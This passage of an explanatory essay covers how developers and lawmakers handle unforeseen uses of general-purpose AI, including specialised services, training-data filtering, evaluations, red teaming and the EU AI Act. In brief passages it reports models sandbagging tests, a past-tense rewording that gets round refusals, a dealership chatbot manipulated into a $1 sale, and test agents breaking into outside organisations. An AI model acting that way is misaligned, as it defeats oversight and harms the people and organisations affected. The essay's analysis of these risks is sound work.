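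That seems right about loss of control, but there are other kinds of risk. A self-driving car can still hit a pedestrian, and a bad software update could affect a whole fleet at once. MegaSyn has the same ratings as AlphaFold, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call easy to control. MegaSyn was also under complete control when it proposed 40,000 dangerous molecules at the request of the people using it. The scheme is much better suited to accidents with agents than to misuse, which may require only a skilled system with no autonomy.

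The scheme also rests mainly on judgement. It has no scale for any of the three properties and no measurements of how risk changes with them. The diagram comes from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing against the development of AGI. The support of many experts shows that they find the idea sensible, not that they have tested it. The incidents of 2026 fit the scheme, since the agents involved were autonomous, general and skilled. But they cannot show which property mattered most, because no one ran the same tests with a system that lacked one of them.

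The Singapore Consensus cites several studies which found that language models are often more willing to carry out harmful requests when working as agents than as chatbots. Because the studies compared the same models in both roles, they come close to isolating the effect of autonomy. Researchers could test the effect of generality in a similar way, by removing some of a model's knowledge and counting how often it still took steps nobody had asked for.

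### Specialised services and an AI without goals

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case for specialisation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources, rather than the single agent with its own goals that many writers had pictured. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose a shape, another calculate the loads and a third estimate the cost, while engineers decided what to build. None of these services would need a goal beyond finishing its own job.

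Taken together, Drexler's services would be general, because they would include a service for developing new services. The collection could therefore take on jobs that nobody had thought of when it began. It resembles the Atari project, in which one general learning method produced many narrow players. Each service would have a stated job that someone could test, which is an advantage, but people could still find unplanned uses for the collection.

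*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2022) discusses specialisation as one way to limit the danger from AI systems that might try to gain power over people. Gaining power should be harder for a system with a narrow range of skills. Carlsmith doubted that developers would keep systems specialised, because breadth is useful in itself and training a system on many tasks may be an efficient way to make it good at one. These pressures were already visible in GPT-3 and have grown since.

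A more recent proposal, "Scientist AI" from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would keep the breadth of a general system but remove its autonomy. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. If a doctor asked whether a new treatment would reduce deaths, the system would estimate the chance and explain the estimate, but it would not arrange a trial. Scientist AI is meant to understand a great deal about the world, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues mention narrowing a system's knowledge to a single field as a separate way to reduce risk.

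Building only systems that answer questions might prevent many unforeseen actions, since such a system cannot cancel a colleague's booking. It would do less to prevent unforeseen uses. People could ask the system about almost anything, including how to cause harm, so it would need a further safeguard. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could estimate the harm an answer might do and withhold the answer if the estimate was too high. They also want to use such a system to block an agent's risky actions before they take effect. Both ideas depend on good estimates of harm, which still require deciding what counts as harm in a situation nobody planned for.

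The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, so it offers arguments rather than results from a finished system. One worry is that someone could easily add agency to such a system. A simple program could query the system for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, report the result back and repeat. The system would still have no goals, but the combination would behave much like an agent.

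### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also make a general-purpose model narrower by removing selected topics from its training text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents useful for making biological weapons. One version of the filter flagged documents containing certain terms, then used a trained classifier to decide which of those to leave out. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

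Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics and had little effect on their scores on unrelated tests. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on biological-threat text to see how easily someone who had downloaded one could restore the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The Singapore Consensus reports that the best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a topic resist a determined attacker for only several hundred steps.

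But O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. A model with a search tool could find such information itself. Filtering is therefore most useful for a downloadable model working alone, and less useful for an agent with web access.

Later work has made the filters more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. If a long article on vaccines contains one dangerous paragraph, a model can still learn from the rest. The method beat document filtering and became more effective as models grew. The paper still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because the classifier identifies tokens by subject and cannot directly identify the ones that teach a dangerous skill. The paper also recommends other safeguards.

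Narrow systems may also need dangerous material filtered out of their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests such filtering on specialised biological models. It also discusses Evo 2, a model trained on genomes that excluded those of certain viruses. Other researchers improved some of its potentially harmful abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without the filtering, so it is hard to tell how much protection the filtering gave. The paper describes an alternative in which developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training, delete those parameters before general release, and give the complete model only to trusted users.

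A government could use the same methods to keep a model from learning about a massacre or an opposition party. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises this objection and warns that someone who altered widely used public data could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The objection is a good reason to publish at least an outline of what a filter removes, but a weaker reason to put weapons instructions back into the training text.

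Filtering has a more basic limit for unforeseen uses, because a developer can only remove a topic after recognising it as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues chose biological weapons because people had worried about them for years. Filtering could not have prevented the hotel owner's fake reviews, because writing them required only ordinary English and some idea of what a hotel is like.

### Putting the parts together

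Even if every developer built narrow systems, other people could combine them. In 2024 a team of chemists described ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to 18 specialised chemistry tools, each with a limited job such as looking up a molecule or planning a reaction. None of the tools could have produced an insect repellent alone, but with GPT-4 choosing among them, the combined system planned how to make one and did so using a laboratory robot.

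In this case the coordinator was a general-purpose model, so a rule against general models would have stopped the project. But a coordinator may not need to be so general. It could be an ordinary program with a fixed sequence of steps, so the whole system would have a fixed job that someone can test. It could also be a person, who can choose any combination of tools but at least sees what passes from one to the next. The problem grows as people let software make more of the choices. A coordinator that can pick any tool in any order, and handle whatever comes back, is close to a general system.

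So narrow parts do not automatically add up to a general whole, and Drexler's services would be safer if people kept control of how they fitted together. But having an engineer approve each exchange between thousands of services would be slow, and most companies would soon automate the approvals. Testers would also have to check pairs and triples of services, and such combinations are what made a general model's skills so hard to list in full.

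### Price and performance

A policy of building only narrow systems would also cost money, and how much depends largely on how often people use each system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a narrow system costs $50,000 to build, mainly because people have to label examples, while adapting a rented general model costs $1,000. Each use then costs one cent with the general model and a hundredth of a cent with the narrow system. The narrow system saves 0.99 cents per use, so it makes up the extra $49,000 after about five million uses. A large email provider would reach that number quickly. A charity that sorts 20,000 letters a year would need almost 250 years, so it would be much better off renting the general model.

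General models have also beaten specialised ones at some single tasks. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the two directly. OpenAI gave its o1 model extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, this specialised version did about as well as the average contestant. A later general model, o3, reached the gold-medal score under the same limit without any strategy written for the contest. The result shows how quickly a general model can overtake a specialised one, but not that specialising was useless, since part of the gain came from o3 being newer.

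Google DeepMind's results in mathematics changed in much the same way. In 2024 its specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad after experts had translated them into a formal language. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 a version of the company's general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary English and scored 35, enough for gold. The two contests set different problems, and Gemini had received some extra mathematical training, but it did not need a separate system for geometry.

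In medicine, extra training on medical text has often added little. Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. When the models answered medical questions after seeing three examples, the medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and about the same in the rest. The models were fairly small and free to download, and exam questions cover only a small part of medicine.

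Specialised systems still outperform general ones at many tasks. In August 2025 Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament between general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won, but Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at about 1200, the level of a casual player. Deep Blue would have beaten it easily in 1997, and a free phone chess program would today. AlphaFold has a similar advantage in predicting protein shapes, because it was designed around molecular geometry and learned from a large database of known structures.

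A small, task-specific system can compete even on a test designed to measure general intelligence. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI test, the only kind of puzzle it had learned, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37%. Some larger models already did better than both, and by the end of the year OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 90%.

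These results suggest that specialisation is worthwhile when a task has an unusual structure, plenty of data or an enormous number of users. Many reading and writing tasks have none of these, and a ban on general models would make the products for them worse or more expensive. This would most hurt people who could not afford a system of their own. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues are probably right that most requests, such as summarising a document, do not need the most capable model available, but a less capable model can still be general.

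Companies often compromise by putting a general model inside a product meant for a single job. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot on its website that used ChatGPT to help people buy cars. Visitors got it to write computer programs, and one got it to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. Although the dealer had a narrow purpose for the chatbot, it still had most of the general model's abilities.

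## How do developers and lawmakers prepare for uses they cannot name?

The car dealer in Watsonville knew what its chatbot was for, but the company behind the underlying model had too many such customers to test for everything they or their visitors might want. Developers of general-purpose models therefore rely on a series of checks that begin before a model is finished and continue for as long as people use it. Lawmakers have begun to require some of these checks. The checks depend on someone's guess about where problems will arise, though they don't need a complete list of uses.

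### Imagining harms and the routes to them

The first check, threat modelling, takes place mostly on paper. Specialists write down who might want to do harm, what steps that person would have to take, and which of those steps a model would help with. They draw on past incidents and on what they expect the model can do. Testers use the resulting scenarios to decide where to look. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, threat modelling is one of the most prominent ways of identifying risks from general-purpose AI, and both Meta and Anthropic use it.

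A team worried about fraud might describe a criminal who picks a company, finds out who pays its bills, writes to that person in the style of the managing director, and collects the money in a bank account opened under a false name. A model could help with the research and the letter but not with opening the account, so the team would test it on the first two. This kind of exercise can reveal an unforeseen use of a familiar ability because the team considers what people might do with the model. Testing the model alone would not reveal such a use. The exercise can't reveal an ability that nobody suspects. It also depends on the team's imagination, and the chemists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had overlooked even the possibility of using their own program for the opposite of its purpose.

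Threat models often rank risks only in words such as "high" or "severe". Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace also use probabilistic risk assessment, tracing a chain of failures and multiplying their probabilities. If a pump fails once in a hundred years and its backup fails one time in a thousand when needed, both should fail together about once in 100,000 years, if the two failures are independent.

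Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply this method to general-purpose models in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The main obstacle is that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power station. A model may also fail in a way that nobody has diagrammed. In their version, assessors therefore examine a system's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each might lead to harm. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band, such as a power of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

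Combining broad probability ranges makes an estimate much more uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harm requires three steps and assessors estimate the chance of each at between 1% and 10%. The chance of all three then lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Such an estimate can still help a developer decide which of two risks to deal with first, and critics can dispute the written assumptions. But the total risk estimate includes only the routes to harm that somebody wrote down, so it leaves out any use that nobody imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample margin for unknown risks, though developers can only guess how large it should be.

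### Testing abilities instead of uses

Developers test models for dangerous abilities because many uses depend on the same few abilities. Of all the methods, this one comes closest to solving the problem that nobody can list every use in advance. For example, many of the crimes someone might commit with a model that is good at hacking depend on finding a security flaw and turning it into a working attack. If a model can't do this, the developer can rule out its help with all of those crimes, including ones nobody has thought of.

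The testers give a model, often with tools attached, exam questions or practical exercises, such as breaking into a practice network. The developer then compares the model's score with a threshold it set beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks contain "if-then commitments", under which a company promises, for example, to tighten security and monitoring if it finds that a model could give a beginner real help with a biological weapon. Under the OpenAI framework that the report summarises, a "High" rating required safeguards, and a "Critical" one required the company to stop further development until its safeguards met a stricter standard. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that a new model would help beginners make biological weapons, and they released it with extra safeguards,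 which they could do without knowing who would ask for such help or why.

This approach does little against harms that require only ordinary abilities, such as the hotel owner's fake reviews, and it misses abilities nobody thought to test for, such as predicting reoffending. Unforeseen actions are a different problem, because an agent that can cancel a colleague's booking may or may not be inclined to.

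Even when an ability is on the list, its test score may mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards, and gives three reasons for it. Nobody can anticipate every failure, many tests do not measure what they are meant to (for instance, because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions), and test scores are poor predictors of behaviour in real use. In one study that the report cites, models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their test scores hardly changed.

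The report adds that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A model may therefore get a low score on a task it is able to do.

A model's safety score can also depend on the format of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared tests of the same models in different formats, including multiple-choice questions and set-ups in which extra software turns the model into an agent. Measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and a result in one format did not reliably predict the size of the difference. If a developer tests a model as a chatbot and a customer then builds an agent from it, the score may no longer apply.

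### From a test score to a laboratory bench

High test scores can also be misleading. By mid-2025, the leading models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and many people feared that the models could coach a beginner through making a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this concern with beginners in a real laboratory.

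The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease.

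The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without models and 40% with them. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Forecasts of AI test scores had mostly been too low, but these forecasts overestimated both the beginners and the help they would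 get.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with models, 68.8% of people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

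The participants' conversations with the models help explain the gap between the models' exam scores and the participants' results in the lab. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often produced the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. An expert might have noticed these mistakes, but a beginner could easily waste a week on them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Experts write biology test questions in technical terms, so a high score mainly reflects what a model can do for someone who already knows what to ask.

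These results do not show that language models are harmless in biology. The models in the trial are more than a year old, the participants had to work alone, and the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory. A trained biologist with a newer model might gain much more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Although exam scores would have led a developer to overestimate how much these beginners could do, relying on this trial could lead it to underestimate the next model.

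### Outside testers, early users and everyone else

Testers who use a fixed set of questions learn only how a model responds to those questions. Red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, can follow up anything odd. A developer gives them access to the model and some instructions, and they return examples of harmful output. The developer can then train the model to avoid such output or use a filter to block it. Researchers have found, for instance, that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round a model's refusals. Testing a longer list of dangerous subjects would not have revealed this weakness, because the rewritten request is still about the same subject.

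The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's members, instructions and tools can all change what it finds, and that finding no problems does not mean the risk is low. Red teams are also better at finding ways to defeat a safeguard than at noticing a use that doesn't require defeating one. For example, if someone talks to a chatbot every night because they are lonely, a tester who read one evening's messages would probably see nothing wrong.

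A developer can learn more about ordinary use by first offering a model to a few customers, or by offering access only through its own computers. These users have their own purposes, so they may reveal something that no employee or tester had thought of. The developer gets their reports and a record of what they did, and can still change or withdraw the model. But the first users may not resemble later ones, as OpenAI's nine uneventful months with GPT-2 showed. The developer also can't learn from a small release what happens when a million people use a model at once, or when one person has relied on it for a year. And a small release comes too late to help with unforeseen actions during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

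After the full release, developers monitor use. They run automatic classifiers over conversations, read complaints and follow up on reports from security firms. They can then close an account, add a filter or write a new threat model for the next version. Monitoring is the only one of these methods that can detect a use nobody had imagined, because it starts from what people do. But somebody usually has to suffer the harm before the developer notices it. Monitoring also fails when a harmful request looks like an innocent one, and developers receive no records from people who run a downloaded copy.

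Developers combine these methods because each one misses something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this to controlling an infection with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works perfectly alone. The comparison works well for known risks. If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten, and they fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But an unforeseen use may get past all three because nobody designed any of them to stop it.

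There is little evidence on how well the whole arrangement works. The same report finds that companies disclose too little about incidents for anyone to measure how much their practices reduce risk, and that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their own frameworks. A study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept them unevenly. The frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, and pay less attention to unlawful surveillance or fake intimate images. Most lack the numerical limits on risk that are normal in aviation and nuclear power. The public hears about some failures but rarely about the harm that safeguards prevented, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

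### From intended purpose to general-purpose models

Lawmakers started instead with what a product is for, as is usual in product-safety law. The European Commission took this approach when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its proposal would ban a few practices and impose strict duties on AI systems for listed "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan.

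Whether a system was on the list depended largely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider (the company that supplies the system) intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Article 3(13) adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse", use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Both definitions are still in the Act.

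They work well for a program that ranks job applicants. Its supplier can foresee that an employer might also use the scores to decide whom to dismiss, and can test for this or warn against it. But OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 in 2021, and could truthfully have described the model's purpose as continuing text, which was not on the list. An employer who built a screening tool from the model would probably have become the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to manage its risks but no access to the training data.

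The 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, which became much more urgent on this point after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The final Act came into force in August 2024. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of its abilities, without reference to any purpose. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many other systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

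Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 51 defines a category of models with "systemic risk", whose abilities are so advanced that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

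A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. For GPT-3, this gives

$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23},$$

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. The advantage of counting operations is that a company can do it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The disadvantage is that the count is only loosely related to danger. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. The Act allows for some of this. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the group, and the provider of a model above it can argue for an exception.

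Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The leading developers were already using most of these methods, but a provider can no longer avoid the duties by describing its product as a text generator.

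### Searching for risks without a name

Article 55 does not explain how a provider should find a risk that nobody has named. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives a more detailed answer. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

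The Code's chapter on safety and security lists four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must always examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and considering what is known about their model and similar ones. They then decide which of these risks could be systemic and write scenarios for them. Their evaluations must include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed set of questions. They must also keep gathering information about the model once it is on the market.

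A company could carry out this duty to search carelessly without breaking any precise rule. An inspector would struggle to prove that the company should have thought of a risk that nobody else had thought of. But the inspector can use the paperwork to judge, for example, whether the company consulted anyone outside its staff or dropped a risk without giving a reason. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm, so that a risk that surprises one company can become known to the rest.

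### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce the duties on models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

By then, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had changed the rest of the timetable, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains the new dates, and the table shows when each group of rules begins to apply.

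| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit |
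| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

The Commission can therefore enforce the rules on models, which the 2021 proposal left out, well before the high-risk rules at the centre of that proposal take effect.

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

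In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that AI companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report has limited use in such cases because companies can only report what they have noticed.

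Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks that come from a model's development, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The agents ended up acting on real organisations, although neither company had meant to test them that way.

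Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027 and said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Nobody has yet established that either company broke the Act.

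Regulators also depend on the companies for most of what they know. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from campaign groups and researchers, who point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urge the EU to develop the means to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

The new ban on systems for making intimate images shows a different way to regulate a general tool. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban applies if making such images is a system's intended purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Being able to make them is not enough on its own. A company that sells a general image editor can't defend itself just by forbidding this use in its terms and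 conditions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This rule is much more precise than a general duty to look for risks, but lawmakers could write it only after people had used image generators to humiliate real women and girls.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

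American law on medical devices still depends on what the supplier intends. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a device if its supplier intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, although Congress has since excluded some software, such as programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent from evidence such as labels, advertising and the product's design. Under its rules, a device does not gain a new intended use merely because the company knows that doctors are using it in a way the FDA has not approved.

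A company that sold Therabot as a treatment for depression would therefore be selling a medical device, and the FDA could demand evidence that it worked. A general chatbot might have almost the same conversation with the same person without being a device, as long as its maker did not present it as a treatment. This would be true even if far more people with depression used the chatbot. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis advises users, but it also bears on whether the product needs the FDA's permission.

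The European rules on general-purpose models cover every large model, however its provider advertises it, so they close this gap. But they are aimed at large-scale harm, and a provider could comply without finding out whether its chatbot gives good advice to someone who is depressed. The American rules can examine a single use more closely, by requiring a clinical trial of one product, while leaving a more popular product alone.

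### Should the law govern uses or models?

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lack of depth is to be expected when the law targets models. A model may write a children's story that is unsuitable for children, a legal document that cites a nonexistent case, or code with a security flaw. These problems have so little in common that a rule covering all of them has to rely on technical properties, such as computing power. Such a rule may miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing power and catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot. The AI Act would not catch the climate model, because its threshold applies only to general-purpose models, but it could still miss the bot.

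Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on how people use AI and on the consequences. They also warn that companies will find ways around a technical definition of AI. European law on genetically modified crops, for example, targeted one laboratory technique, so some seed producers switched to radiation and chemicals, which alter a plant's genes at random and may be no safer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing from how little a model can know about its user. The text of a phishing email may be ordinary, since the danger often lies in a link or attachment that the sender adds later. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse much normal business correspondence. An email provider can better stop the fraud because it can see the link and the sender's address.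 Similarly, a booking website can detect that two hundred glowing reviews came from one computer, which the model that wrote them cannot.

This argument is strong for everyday misuse, and it matches how courts usually assign blame. Wang and colleagues note that nobody holds telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan over the phone. The argument is weaker when nobody who knows the context can step in later. If someone downloads a model and asks it how to make a pathogen more infectious, for example, there may be no email provider or booking website in between. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, argues for rules on the most advanced models on the grounds that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that a model can spread quickly beyond its maker's control.

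Even then, safeguards outside the model can prevent harm. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" that runs from a person's intention, through an idea and a genetic sequence, to a living organism and its release. Somebody who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can make suppliers check their customers. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this view, because most beginners failed at the practical work even with a fully equipped laboratory and unfiltered models. The result is less reassuring about trained biologists, for whom the practical work is a smaller obstacle.

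Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology itself only if regulating its uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They think biological weapons may meet these conditions, and suggest that requiring image generators to block intimate pictures of real people might too. Both harms are already known, and the conditions are less useful for dealing with unforeseen ones.

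Existing law often does more about unforeseen uses than a new law on AI could. Consumer law in Europe and the United States already forbids fake reviews, whether a hotel owner writes them or has a model do it. Existing law deals less well with the attack on Hugging Face. No customer had chosen a use for the agents and no product had reached the market, so a law about uses would not have applied until the agents were inside another company's computers. Laws against hacking could apply after the break-in, but only a duty on the developer could have required it to secure the test beforehand.

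## Why should technical leaders take part in the discussion, and who else should?

Many people think that technical leaders, who direct AI research in companies and universities, should take part in public discussion of what they build, partly because lawmakers need their expertise. A law requiring secure tests is only as good as lawmakers' understanding of what makes a test secure, and most of the people who understand such tests work for the developers.

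If nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model, its builders have no special authority on what people will do with it, so the problem of unforeseen uses is not by itself a reason to include them in the discussion. But somebody has to decide how long to test a model, who gets it first, which topics to leave out of its training text and how much remaining risk to accept. These decisions affect people who never agreed to them, so they are a proper subject for public discussion. Technical leaders belong in that discussion if they can add something that others can't.

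### What builders can add

Employees of AI companies often use a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can, so they are usually the first to see what it can do. They are better placed to report a new ability than to forecast one, as experts' record of predicting AI test results suggests. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating models' abilities.

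Builders can also change the system, for example by filtering its training text, withholding a payment tool or postponing a release. A teacher who finds that half her class is handing in essays written by ChatGPT can only change how she sets homework.

A third reason is that if the builders stay silent, others will speak for them. In 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, warned that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". Many researchers found this ridiculous, since their best programs could only just recognise speech and objects in photographs. After that year's NIPS conference, the main meeting in machine learning, Neil Lawrence and a few other researchers talked at the banquet about how such warnings might affect their work. They had different priorities but agreed to join the debate, because otherwise someone else would speak for them. The 2015 conference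 included a well-attended symposium on the social effects of machine learning.

This is the weakest reason, because it is partly about protecting research from bad publicity. Researchers can improve the debate by correcting claims that a speech recogniser is about to take over the world. But being right about the systems of 2014 gave them little insight into GPT-3, which appeared only six years later.

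The case for taking part also depends on a person's job. A professor who publishes a general learning method has no records of what people do with it and can't withdraw it. The head of research at a company with a popular chatbot has those records and can change the product, so by this argument they have a much heavier duty to take part.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what a technology will do, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that looked into the motor car in the 1900s, when Parliament could still have shaped the car industry fairly easily. The commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust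 it threw up from untarred roads.

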